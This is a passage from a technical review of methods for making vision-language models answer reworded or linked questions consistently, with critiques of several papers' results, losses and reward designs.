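Consistency matters more in medicine, because two doctors may ask about the same scan in different words. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing or Guessing?*, trained medical VLMs with a method they call Consistency and Contrastive Learning (CCL). They also built RoMed, a set of 144,000 questions derived from the existing RAD-VQA, SLAKE and PathVQA datasets.

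RoMed includes rewordings of each original question at the level of the word, the sentence and the meaning. A medical VLM captions the image, a medical reasoning model reasons from the caption to the known answer, and GPT-4o uses both outputs to write the new questions and their answers. GPT-4o then checks its own questions and answers, and the paper reports no error rate from human checks.

CCL averages two losses. The first, named "consistency", adds up the ordinary cross-entropy on the original question and its three rewordings, without comparing the answers to one another. The second, a contrastive loss, pulls the internal representations of the four versions together and pushes away those of every other question in the batch, including questions with the same answer. ConClaT pushes away only questions with different answers.

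For the version of LLaVA-Med built on the language model Phi-2, accuracy on RoMed's yes-or-no questions shows how much each part contributes.

| Training | RAD-VQA part | SLAKE part | PathVQA part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 63.9 | 71.9 | 64.1 |
| "Consistency" part only | 65.0 | 73.5 | 64.9 |
| Contrastive part only | 74.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 |
| Both | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.8 |

The second row matches the results that Jiang and colleagues report elsewhere for plain fine-tuning on RoMed, as expected, since the loss is the same. Extra wordings alone improved results by less than two points. On PathVQA, the two parts added 0.8 and 5.9 points separately but 18.7 together, and the paper does not explain why the combined gain is so much larger than the sum.

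CCL also improved accuracy on the original yes-or-no questions, from 79.8% to 88.2% on RAD-VQA and by smaller amounts on the other two datasets. Doubling the number of rewordings raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on each part of RoMed.

The abstract reports a 50% improvement in answer consistency on RoMed, but the published consistency measures do not support that figure. The mean absolute deviation (MAD), which is the average distance of the answers in a group from their mean, fell by 18% to 28%, depending on the model and dataset. The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell by 9% to 29%. Recall, which measures correctness rather than consistency, did rise by 52% in relative terms on the open-ended RAD-VQA questions, from 35.6 to 54.1 for the Phi-2 model.

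Both measures have problems. If each answer scores between 0 and 1, the MAD cannot exceed 0.5, or 50 on a percentage scale, yet five of the six baseline values are above 50. The CV mixes agreement with accuracy. A model that answers three of four wordings correctly has a CV of 58%, and one that answers only one correctly has a CV of 173%, although in both cases one score differs from the other three. A rise in accuracy can therefore lower the CV even if the answers disagree just as much.

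One peer reviewer asked for tests on other medical datasets and for the separate effect of each type of rewording. Jiang and colleagues replied that they had used the same benchmarks as LLaVA-Med and would study each type of rewording in future work. The conference page doesn't link to code or data, so other researchers cannot easily check the large combined gain.

### Fine-tuning a medical model on 500 pairs

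Sadanandan and Behzadan applied the KL loss from the start of this section to MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM from Google. They took their questions from *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of reworded medical questions on which nine models changed their answers 3% to 37% of the time. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes under rewording, so it equals 100% minus consistency.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and adds a trainable adapter, the product of two thin matrices, to each chosen weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 32,000 numbers to train instead of a million. The adapters in MedGemma had 4.38 million parameters in total, about 0.1% of the model. The part of the model that processes images stayed frozen.

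#### How they chose the layers

Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the layers based on their search for the cause of the flips. They collected 158 cases in which MedGemma changed its answer and examined layer 17 with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, most of them inactive. In one case, the model answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a confident "yes" (a margin of 8.75) and "Is pleural fluid present?" with a slight "no" (−0.625). Feature 3818 was inactive for the first wording and strongly active for the second.

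Removing the feature's contribution moved the second margin to 2.0, which restored the "yes" and recovered 28% of the gap. Removing randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average. This was a single example. Across more examples, *PSF-Med* reports that ablating the same feature recovered 44.8% of the margin on average and fully reversed 15% of flips.

What the feature represents is less clear. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested it on differently worded questions about a collapsed lung and concluded that it separates questions asking whether a finding is present from questions asking whether it can be ruled out. But the feature responded to only one of the two pleural questions, even though both ask about presence.

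Based on this evidence, they placed adapters in layers 15 to 19. They then tried other positions on 355 validation examples. Without adapters, the average margin difference between wordings on these examples was 1.87.

| Layers with adapters | Average margin difference |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 5 to 9, chosen at random | 0.30 |
| All, 0 to 33 | 0.34 |
| 15 to 19, chosen from the analysis | 0.38 |
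| 25 to 33 | 0.70 |

Every reported layer range eliminated flips on this set, but five randomly chosen layers reduced the margin difference more than the five selected using the analysis. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early adapters act before the model starts to process wordings differently, but they did not test this explanation.

#### Training on agreement alone

They first trained with only the KL term, expecting the model to reach the correct answers as it learned to answer reworded questions consistently. After one pass through the data, the model answered "yes" to every question. Accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions for which "yes" was correct.

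The pleural example helps explain why this easily lowers the loss. Its disagreement term is about 3.05. Adding 10 to both margins turns both answers into a near-certain "yes" and lowers the term to 0.0004, although the margins still differ by 9.375. A general shift towards one word reduces the loss on many pairs at once, without the model learning anything about pleural fluid. In the collapsed model, there was also almost no difference between the margins.

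The KL term is zero whether the model answers every question correctly or always answers "yes". Always answering "yes" is easier to learn because it does not require the image or the question.

#### Results with the combined loss

For the main experiment, Sadanandan and Behzadan set λ to 1.0 and trained for three passes over 500 labelled pairs from MIMIC-CXR, an American collection of chest X-rays. They tested on 158 other questions from that collection, half with the answer "yes", and on 250 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection not used in training.

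| | MIMIC-CXR before | MIMIC-CXR after | PadChest before | PadChest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Average margin difference | 1.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

On MIMIC-CXR, flips fell from 23 to 7 and correct answers from 133 to 130. Only the drop in flips is statistically significant. The trained model answered "yes" 76 times and "no" 82 times, so it had not collapsed to a single answer. The lower flip rate on PadChest suggests that the model learned something more general than the phrasing of one dataset. The accuracy gain there is about seven or eight questions, and Sadanandan and Behzadan report no significance test for it.

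These figures do not show whether the newly consistent answers were correct. If accuracy refers to the original wordings, the model answered somewhere between 110 and 133 questions correctly under both wordings before training, and between 123 and 130 afterwards. That number could therefore have risen by as much as 20 or fallen by as much as 10. The model gave the same wrong answer to both wordings on at least 21 questions after training, compared with between 2 and 25 before.

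The description of the test data is also inconsistent. One passage says the evaluation used 200 pairs chosen because the model was nearly undecided on them, but the results cover 158 questions. If the researchers selected those 158 in the same way, the 14.6% flip rate overstates how often ordinary rewordings change MedGemma's answer.

The study compares the adapters with the original model but not with adapters trained on the same pairs using cross-entropy alone, so some of the improvement may come simply from training on 500 labelled examples in two wordings each. It also does not test the trained model without images. *PSF-Med* recommends such a test because some models with low flip rates ignored the picture. An accuracy of 82% on evenly split answers makes it less likely that the model ignores the picture here, but a model can still infer some answers from the wording of the question.

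### Why the accuracy term works and how to weight it

Cross-entropy prevents a permanent collapse to one constant answer, because that answer is wrong on part of the data and the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. With any λ above zero, the loss reaches its minimum only when the model assigns probability 1 to the correct answer under both wordings. The size of λ still matters because training stops long before that point and all questions share the same adapters.

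The pair with P(yes) at 0.9 and 0.6 shows how the two terms affect the margins. In the table, a positive number is a push towards "yes", calculated from the slope of the loss.

| Source of the push | Wording with P(yes) = 0.9 | Wording with P(yes) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement term | −0.23 | +0.37 |
| Cross-entropy if "yes" is correct | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Cross-entropy if "no" is correct | −0.90 | −0.60 |

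When "no" is correct, both margins move towards "no" at λ = 1, since the second wording receives −0.60 + 0.37 = −0.23. If λ is below about 0.61, the disagreement term outweighs the supervised term on that wording and moves its margin towards the wrong answer. When "yes" is correct, the disagreement term initially lowers the model's confidence in its better answer unless λ exceeds about 2.3.

A confident mistake under one wording can have a stronger effect on the other. Suppose the correct answer is "no" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 under the first wording and 0.4 under the second, so that only its second answer is correct. With λ at 1, the first update still pushes the second answer towards "yes", and preventing that would take a λ above about 2.2. Later updates should reverse the shift as cross-entropy corrects the first answer, provided training lasts long enough.

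Sadanandan and Behzadan found in preliminary runs that weights above 1.0 reduced the gain in consistency and weights below 1.0 risked partial collapse, though they published no results for other values. They describe λ = 1.0 as giving the two objectives equal weight, but the formula adds two cross-entropies and averages two divergences. In the first example, with "yes" correct, cross-entropy contributes 0.62 to the loss and disagreement contributes 0.27. A weight of 1.0 therefore cannot be reused unchanged in a loss that averages its terms differently.

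A safer way to choose λ is to train with several values and compare joint correctness on labelled validation pairs. One run should omit the disagreement term, to show whether the term improves on ordinary training with both wordings. The share of "yes" answers is worth tracking from the first pass onwards, because MedGemma collapsed within one pass.

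## Rewarding agreement in reinforcement learning

The losses described so far need a correct answer for every training question. Jing and colleagues trained ConVLM on pairs that had only GPT-4.1's pseudo-answers, many of which were wrong. They therefore used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for matching the pseudo-answer and one for agreeing with the model's own answer to the linked question.

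### How ConVLM learns from a pair

The training images are 5,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday scenes. For each image, training goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a yes-or-no question, a linked question with two options, and a pseudo-answer to each. It can decline if the image is too simple.
2. The model under training, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 or 7 billion parameters, reasons step by step and answers each question eight times.
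3. Each rollout earns an accuracy reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-answer, and 0 otherwise.
4. Each rollout also earns an agreement reward between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight γ of 0.5.
5. GRPO converts the total rewards within each group of eight into advantages and updates the model. Jing and colleagues left out the usual KL penalty.

They tested two versions of the agreement reward. Let oᵢ be the i-th answer to the first question and o′ⱼ the j-th answer to the second, and let c be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they do not. With G rollouts per question, the rewards for oᵢ are

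sample-wise: c(oᵢ, o′ᵢ)

group-wise: (1/G) × the sum over all j of c(oᵢ, o′ⱼ)

The sample-wise reward compares an answer with the answer that has the same number in the other group. The group-wise reward compares it with every answer in the other group and averages the results. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) had already used a group-wise reward for text-only models, scoring each rollout by its average word overlap with the rollouts for other paraphrases of the question. *GRPO-CARE* (2026) also rewards "consistency", but uses the word to mean that a model's reasoning supports its final answer.

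This example uses four rollouts per question instead of eight, and a photograph in which the batter has hit the ball. The correct answers are "yes" and "away", and the pseudo-answers match them. The table shows the rewards for the first question's rollouts.

| Rollout | First answer | Second answer | Accuracy reward | Total, sample-wise | Advantage | Total, group-wise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
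| 1 | yes | away | 1 | 1.5 | +0.82 | 1.375 | +0.58 |
| 2 | yes | towards | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.375 | +0.58 |
| 3 | yes | away | 1 | 1.5 | +0.82 | 1.375 | +0.58 |
| 4 | no | away | 0 | 0 | −1.63 | 0.125 | −1.73 |

The first three rollouts give the same correct answer, and the group-wise reward treats them alike. Under the sample-wise reward, the second has an advantage of zero only because it has the same number as the one "towards" answer. If "towards" had come fourth instead of second, all four sample-wise pairs would have agreed, even though each group contained a mistake.

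This noise persists even when every rollout matches the pseudo-answer, where accuracy alone would provide no training signal. If half of the partners disagree, the sample-wise reward still gives half of these identical answers an advantage of +1 and the other half −1. The update then favours some chains of reasoning over others because of the order in which the model produced them. The group-wise reward gives every answer an advantage of zero in this case.

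### What a wrong pseudo-answer does

Jing and colleagues say that the agreement reward does not rely on strict correctness. In their implementation, however, two answers agree if both match their pseudo-answers or both fail to match them, so the pseudo-answers supply the answer map. When each question has two possible answers, the pseudo-answers have no other effect on the reward, because reversing both at once leaves every agreement score unchanged.

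The next table gives the sample-wise advantages for the same four rollouts when GPT-4.1 makes mistakes.

| First and second answer | Both pseudo-answers correct | First one wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong, agreement reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, away | +0.82 | −0.82 | 0 | +1 |
| yes, towards | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |
| yes, away | +0.82 | −0.82 | 0 | +1 |
| no, away | −1.63 | +1.63 | +1.41 | −1 |

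If GPT-4.1 wrongly writes "no" for the first question and correctly writes "away" for the second, the implementation treats "no" and "away" as agreeing. Both rewards then favour the mistake, and every advantage is the negative of its correct value.

If both pseudo-answers are wrong, the agreement reward weakens the push towards the mistake but cannot reverse it, because the accuracy reward is larger. With γ at 0.5, a rollout that matches the pseudo-answer earns at least 1, and any other rollout earns at most 0.5. In this example, a group-wise reward would need a weight above 2 to reverse the push.

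The agreement reward is therefore more reliable when errors come in pairs, as GPT-4.1's often did. If errors were independent, the agreement reward would be less reliable than the accuracy reward. With 20% of pseudo-answers wrong, the accuracy reward would be wrong for 20% of questions, while the agreement reward would be reversed for the 32% of pairs with exactly one wrong pseudo-answer.

### The ConVBench test

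ConVBench covers actions and states, complex counting, spatial reasoning, causes and intentions, common sense, and time. The counting questions include scenes with mirrors, where a reflection should not count as a second person. The spatial questions use images with at least five objects. Most images come from COCO, but the commonsense pairs start from questions in VCR, an existing dataset. A model added a linked yes-or-no question to each VCR question.

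The counts from the human check leave it unclear whether the finished test contains 686 pairs or 539. The published scores fit categories of 176, 103, 103, 103, 101 and 100 pairs, which total 686, so that figure is probably right. If so, either the counts from the human check are wrong or the rejected pairs are still in the test.

ConVBench reports consistency and joint correctness, which it calls "robust accuracy". It counts a pair as consistent if both answers are correct or both are wrong. The averages below weight each category equally.

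| Model | Consistency | Joint correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 41.89% | 33.23% |
| ConVLM-3B | 69.34% | 64.44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 53.32% | 32.75% |
| ConVLM-7B | 73.36% | 66.83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.17% | 59.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.99% | 70.76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.76% | 71.04% |

The share of pairs with both answers correct roughly doubled at both model sizes, while the share with both wrong fell, from 20.6% to 6.5% for the larger model. Training therefore did not raise consistency by making the model wrong more often.

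Jing and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance on both metrics. That is true among the open models they tested, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have higher averages than ConVLM-7B. GPT-4.1 has an unusual advantage because it wrote the questions. The closed models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

The table gives the untrained 3B model's average consistency as 41.89%, but its scores in the six categories average 44.44%. Its published average for joint correctness does match the category scores. If the category consistency scores are right, training raised consistency by about 25 points, not the published 27. The same model's counting scores, 46.66% and 38.33%, are impossible on a test of 100 pairs but would fit one of 60.

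### How much of the consistency comes from accuracy

A model that makes fewer mistakes will contradict itself less often even if it never connects the two questions. The published scores allow a rough estimate of this effect. If J is joint correctness and C is consistency, the model answers exactly one question correctly in a share 1 − C of the pairs. Its average accuracy on single questions is therefore

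p = J + (1 − C)/2

For ConVLM-3B, this is 64.44% + 15.33%, or about 79.8%. If the model's errors on the two questions were independent and equally common, its expected consistency would be

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 67.7%. The table repeats the calculation for other models. These estimates do not appear in the paper, and they are approximate because they treat the six categories as one and assume that both questions in a pair are equally difficult. They use 44.4% as the untrained 3B model's consistency.

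| Model | Estimated accuracy | Consistency with independent errors | Actual consistency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 61.0% | 52.4% | 44.4% | −8.0 |
| ConVLM-3B | 79.8% | 67.7% | 69.3% | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 56.1% | 50.7% | 53.3% | +2.6 |
| ConVLM-7B | 80.2% | 68.2% | 73.4% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 72.1% | 75.0% | +2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 71.3% | 76.8% | +5.4 |

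ConVLM-3B is only 1.6 points more consistent than a model with the same accuracy whose mistakes fall at random, and with 686 pairs, that difference could easily be chance. Higher accuracy alone would account for about 15 points of its 25-point gain in consistency.

The difference for ConVLM-7B is too large to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't prove that the model connects the questions. Both questions are about the same image, and a crowded or blurred image makes both harder, so mistakes on the two would tend to occur together even if the model handled each question separately.

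The rest of the smaller model's gain comes from where it started: before training, it gave contradictory answers more often than independent errors would explain. This can happen when a model is much better at one kind of question than the other. For example, accuracies of 81% and 41% on the two kinds would reproduce both of its scores almost exactly.

An accuracy of 41% is below chance for two options, so some of the model's answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. The ConVLM reward matches strings, and a benchmark scored the same way could reject "towards" when the listed answer is "optionA". Another open model, DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, has a consistency of 62.08% but a joint correctness of only 4.38%, which implies that it answered about 23% of the questions correctly. Random guessing in the right format should score higher. Part of ConVLM's improvement may therefore come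 from learning the answer format.

### What the ablations separate

Jing and colleagues changed one part of the 3B model's training at a time and also compared reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training on the same pairs. Besides ConVBench, they used V\*Bench, a test of fine visual detail.

| Training of the 3B model | Consistency | Joint correctness | V\*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
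| None | 41.89% | 33.23% | 64.39% |
| Accuracy + 0.5 × agreement | 69.34% | 64.44% | 80.21% |
| Accuracy + 0.3 × agreement | 67.41% | 60.26% | 76.25% |
| Agreement only | 67.12% | 61.74% | 75.51% |
| Different training data | 49.89% | 41.69% | 75.39% |
| Supervised training | 72.55% | 67.04% | 57.72% |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 73.78% | 67.94% | 76.04% |

The paper labels the third row "without consistency", but that run still has an agreement reward with a weight of 0.3. No run uses the generated pairs with the accuracy reward alone, so the experiments show the effect of lowering the agreement weight from 0.5 to 0.3 but not the total effect of the agreement reward.

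The effect of lowering the agreement weight to 0.3 is also hard to interpret. Joint correctness fell by 4.18 points with that change, but by only 2.70 points when the accuracy reward was removed entirely. A weight near 0.5 may be a good balance. The published figures do not include repeated runs, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain why the smaller change had the larger effect.

Training on agreement alone did not lead to the collapse that Sadanandan and Behzadan saw with their KL loss. A model that always chooses "yes" and the second option agrees with itself only on pairs where "yes" corresponds to the second option. If GPT-4.1 varies the order of the options, such a model earns the reward on about half the pairs.

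A model might raise its ConVBench score without looking more carefully at the images, because GPT-4.1 may have copied the same answer pattern into both the training data and the benchmark. In every worked example in its prompt for training data, the answers are "yes" and the second option. The prompts for most of the benchmark use the same baseball example. Counting how often each answer is correct in the two sets would show whether GPT-4.1 copied the pattern.

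Changing the training data had the largest effect on ConVBench. Replacing the generated pairs with 5,000 random examples from the training set of *Pixel Reasoner* (2025), a method that rewards a VLM for using operations on the image while it reasons, lowered joint correctness by 22.75 points. Changing the rewards lowered it by 2.70 and 4.18 points.

The result doesn't show how much the quality of the generated questions mattered. The generated pairs came from prompts similar to the benchmark's, so they also taught the model the benchmark's format. The replacement examples also aren't linked in pairs, and Jing and colleagues don't explain how they calculated agreement for them. If they left out the agreement reward, this run changed both the data and the reward.

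The commonsense category differs more from the training format because its original questions come from VCR and can have four options. ConVLM-3B raised joint correctness in this category from 40.59% to 61.39%. This gain of about 21 points is smaller than the average gain of 31 points, but it suggests that the model learned more than the two-option format.

The results of supervised training give a more direct reason to doubt that the agreement reward is needed. Supervised training has no term for agreement, yet it produced higher consistency and joint correctness on ConVBench than reinforcement learning did. Correcting individual answers was evidently enough to make the pairs more consistent. Reinforcement learning did better only on V\*Bench, where supervised training lowered the model's score by 6.67 points.

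### The gain on V\*Bench

*V* (2023) introduced V\*Bench to test whether models can find small details in large, crowded images. It has 191 images, with 115 questions about attributes such as colour and 76 about the relative position of two objects. The rise from 64.39% to 80.21% means about 30 more correct answers. Because the test contains no linked pairs, it measures ordinary accuracy but not consistency.

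The run with replacement data reached 75.39%, so 11.0 of the 15.8 points gained did not require the generated pairs. The remaining gap is about nine questions, and so is the gap between the full method and agreement alone.

Results from *Pixel Reasoner* support the same interpretation. Its training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 70.4% to 84.3% without rewarding agreement between linked questions. ConVLM-7B scored 84.90%, about one question more. On InfoVQA, a test of reading infographics, *Pixel Reasoner* scored 84.0 and ConVLM-7B 81.90, compared with 80.70 for the starting model. Jing and colleagues omit *Pixel Reasoner* from this comparison, although they used its training data and most of the scores they list for other models match those it reports. They attribute ConVLM-7B's small gain on InfoVQA to the test's emphasis on reading text, which their training pairs did not target.

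They also varied the number of training images. Most of the improvement on ConVBench came from the first 2,000, and progress slowed after 3,000.

### Agreement without pseudo-answers

Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) compare rewards for agreement and correctness more cleanly in *The Art of Interrogation*. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on true-or-false questions about which of two objects is further left, closer to the camera, larger, or nearer to a third. They rewarded one version for matching correct labels and the other only for agreement, using the same images and alterations for both.

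The researchers worked out how the two answers should relate from the changes they made to the image and question. They mirrored, cropped or recoloured the image, swapped the two objects in the question, or reversed the relation, for example from "left" to "right", applying each change with a probability of one half. Each change either preserves the answer or reverses it, so the number of reversals determines whether the two answers should match, even if neither answer is known.

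| Average accuracy over four tasks | Untrained | Agreement only | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |

Rewarding agreement alone produced 87% of the gain that training with correct labels did for the smaller model, and 83% for the larger. The models were trained on indoor photographs but also improved on outdoor driving scenes. When training and test used the same task, the 7B model gained 14.7 points on these scenes from agreement and 15.6 from labels.

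This works because the models already answered more questions correctly than incorrectly. Suppose 70% of the rollouts for the altered question are correct. A correct rollout for the original question then agrees with 70% of them, while an incorrect one agrees with only 30%. The reward therefore favours the correct answer, even though that answer isn't used to calculate it. If most of the rollouts for the altered question are wrong, the reward favours an incorrect answer.

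The mix of alterations also discourages constant answers. Half of the pairs require the answer to change, so a model that always answers "true" earns the reward only half the time. However, Uscidda and colleagues still used labels in choosing the questions, relying on three-dimensional annotations to select objects whose relation was unambiguous. Agreement may be less reliable on ordinary photographs.

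#### Wrong labels

They also tested how wrong labels affect the comparison by training the 7B model on all four tasks together and reversing some of the labels at random.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.5% |
| Labels with 10% reversed | 84.1% |
| Agreement only | 83.8% |
| Labels with 20% reversed | 82.6% |
| Labels with 30% reversed | 79.6% |
| Labels with 40% reversed | 76.4% |

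Agreement became a better signal than the labels at a label error rate between 10% and 20%. This directly supports the idea behind ConVLM, but under easier conditions. Reversing a label here leaves the answer map intact, whereas one wrong pseudo-answer in ConVLM also reverses the agreement reward. The researchers expect agreement to overtake labels at an even lower error rate with real annotation errors, which tend to cluster on difficult questions. They did not test this, and the model's own answers may also be worse on those questions.

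#### How to pair the rollouts

Uscidda and colleagues compared the same two pairing schemes as ConVLM, calling the sample-wise version "random" and the group-wise version "one-to-all". Both give the same reward on average, but the group-wise reward varies less. The group-wise version also reached higher accuracy in their tests (75.8% compared with 74.7%).

Jing and colleagues found the opposite. Training the 3B model on agreement alone gave these results:

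| Agreement reward | Consistency | Joint correctness | V\*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise | 67.12% | 61.74% | 75.51% |
| Group-wise | 66.83% | 59.19% | 72.77% |

ConVLM uses the sample-wise reward on this basis, but the gap on V\*Bench is only about five questions, and the group-wise version's lower variance is a reason to expect it to do at least as well. The two studies used different questions and model sizes, so neither result settles which version is better in general.

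A third scheme outperformed both in the spatial tests, reaching 76.8%. It matches the rollouts one to one so that as few pairs as possible agree. In the baseball example, three "yes" answers and one "no" are matched with three "away" answers and one "towards". Some matchings would make all four pairs agree, but this scheme puts a "yes" with "towards" and the "no" with "away", so only two pairs agree.

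Using the least favourable matching lowers the reward for guessing. A model that guesses at random on true-or-false questions receives an average agreement reward of about 1/√(πK) for K rollouts, or 0.20 with eight, compared with 0.5 under the other two schemes. Rollouts without a readable answer receive no agreement reward, whereas ConVLM's rule, taken literally, would count two unreadable answers as agreeing because neither matches its pseudo-answer.

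The matching outperformed both alternatives on all four tasks and in all 12 tests of transfer between tasks. It works by exposing disagreement between rollouts, so it cannot help when every rollout makes the same mistake and the mistakes fit the answer map.

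## When both answers agree and both are wrong

Whether an agreement reward pushes a model towards the truth depends on which answers the model already prefers. Suppose a question has four options, and the model picks the correct one in 40% of its rollouts and each wrong one in 20%, with the same proportions on the linked question. If a rollout's reward is the share of the linked question's rollouts that agree with it, a correct rollout gets 0.4 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28, so correct rollouts get 0.12 more than average and wrong ones 0.08 less.

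On a yes-or-no question with the same 40% accuracy, the result reverses. All wrong rollouts give the same answer, so a wrong rollout agrees with 60% of the others and a correct one with only 40%. The average reward is 0.52, so correct rollouts score 0.12 below average and wrong ones 0.08 above.

The expected reward for an answer is the probability that the model gives the matching answer to the linked question. The correct answer to one question therefore earns the highest expected reward when the correct answer to the other is the model's most common answer, even without a majority. With four options, if 40% of rollouts on the linked question are correct and 45% make the same mistake, the answer that matches the mistake has the higher expected reward.

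### When one question is harder than the other

*Co-RL* (2026) analyzes a model that treats its own majority answer to a two-option question as correct. The model's accuracy rises if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. The paper also gives equations for two models that label each other's answers, where each model improves as long as the other is right more than half the time. The same equations describe a linked pair of two-option questions if training on one question doesn't affect the answers to the other.

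Because the equations treat right and wrong symmetrically, both answers end up correct if the two starting accuracies add up to more than 100%, and wrong if they add up to less. If a model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and its partner 40%, both end up correct. Accuracy on the first question dips at the start, but accuracy on the second rises above 50% before the first falls below it. With starting accuracies of 60% and 30%, both end up wrong, even though the model usually answered the first question correctly before training.

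This favours pairs in which the correct answer changes. Suppose a model says "left" 70% of the time whatever the image shows, and the correct answer is "right". Its accuracy is 30% under both the original wording and a paraphrase, so rewarding agreement strengthens the mistake. If the original is instead paired with a mirrored image, the correct answer for the mirrored image is "left", and the model's accuracy on it is 70%. The two accuracies add up to 100%, and training reduces the bias until the model says "left" half the time. If the model also uses the image enough to raise both accuracies slightly, the sum exceeds 100% and training strengthens the correct answers. This may partly explain why rewarding agreement worked so well for Uscidda and colleagues, who reversed the expected answer in half of their pairs.

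### When the pair shares its errors

If a model gets one question about a blurred photograph wrong, it is likely to get a second question about that photograph wrong too. In an invented example, a model averages 70% accuracy on each of two sets of 100 linked yes-or-no question pairs. In the first set, it answers each question correctly in 70% of rollouts. In the second, it answers each question correctly in 90% of rollouts for 75 of the pairs and in 10% for the other 25.

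| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated in 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts that agree with a linked rollout | 70% | 87% |
| Wrong rollouts that agree with a linked rollout | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy if every pair settles on its favoured answer | 100% | 75% |

The difference between the first two rows shows how well agreement separates right from wrong across the whole set. If a is the accuracy on each question and ρ is the correlation between answering one correctly and answering the other correctly, the difference is

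(2a − 1)(1 − ρ)

It is 0.4 when the errors are independent and about 0.17 in the second set, where ρ is 0.57. It is zero if the model always gets both questions right or both wrong.

GRPO makes results on the second set worse than this average suggests, because it compares each rollout only with others for the same question. In each of the 25 hard pairs, a wrong rollout agrees with 90% of its partners and a correct one with 10%, so training pushes the model away from the few correct answers it still gives.

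### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives a detailed theory of this process for a single question. It studies self-consistency training, which rewards a rollout for agreeing with other rollouts for the same question. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, the expected reward for that answer is also pᵢ. Its advantage is pᵢ − S, where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers. Common answers have positive advantages, so they become more common until the model gives one answer almost every time.

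Exploration is any term in the reward or loss that keeps the probabilities spread out. The simplest version in the theory pulls all n answers towards equal probability with strength c. The model's score for answer i, before conversion into a probability, then changes at the rate

pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

With three or more answers, this gives three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, almost every starting point leads to a single dominant answer, and it is the answer that led at the start.
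- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the model always ends up giving all answers equally often.
- Between these values, both outcomes are possible and the starting probabilities decide.

For four options, the boundaries are 0.25 and 0.33. The theory's formulas give these results for a model that starts with 40% on one answer and 20% on each of the others:

| Strength of exploration, c | Final share of the leading answer |
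|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 82% |
| 0.30 | 66% |
| 0.33 | 25% |

The last value lies just inside the middle regime. A leading answer that started at 50% would survive there and settle at about 55%.

The table is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong. Hwang and Hwang prove that when the update treats all answers alike, the order of their probabilities never changes. Two answers with equal probability receive identical updates, so they stay tied. A trailing answer would have to tie with the leader before overtaking it, so it can never take the lead. Exploration can therefore keep a correct minority answer among the samples, but it cannot make that answer the most probable one.

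Changing which answer wins the vote requires information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) lists several attempts to supply this information, including tools that check solutions before the vote and verifiers trained alongside the model.

Hwang and Hwang tested the theory on 128 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a text-only model. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without exploration, the model's answers collapsed onto a single answer on between 66% and 79% of the eligible problems within 200 steps. A bonus for rare answers cut this to 2% or less. With the bonus, the model produced at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it.

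Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 35.4% to 48.1% without the bonus, but only to 36.5% with it. When a separate model picked the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 60.3% for solutions from the untrained model, 56.9% after training with the bonus, and 52.6% after training without it. On these deliberately difficult problems, the bonus reduced the drop in best-of-32 accuracy, but the untrained model was still the best source of candidates.

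The right strength of exploration also depends on the reward. With ten answers and groups of 16 rollouts, the theory puts the boundaries at 0.0875 and 0.2431 for the agreement reward, and at 0.363 and 0.766 for a reward that goes only to the group's most common answer. A strength of 0.3 would therefore prevent collapse under the agreement reward but guarantee it under the other.

Staying close to the original model also limits the damage in another way. *SIMIT* (2026) studies VLMs that train themselves at test time, and analyses a reward for matching the majority answer when the reference model is fixed. If the majority is wrong, the first exact update lowers the probability of the correct answer, but repeating the update does not lower it further.

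#### What carries over to linked pairs

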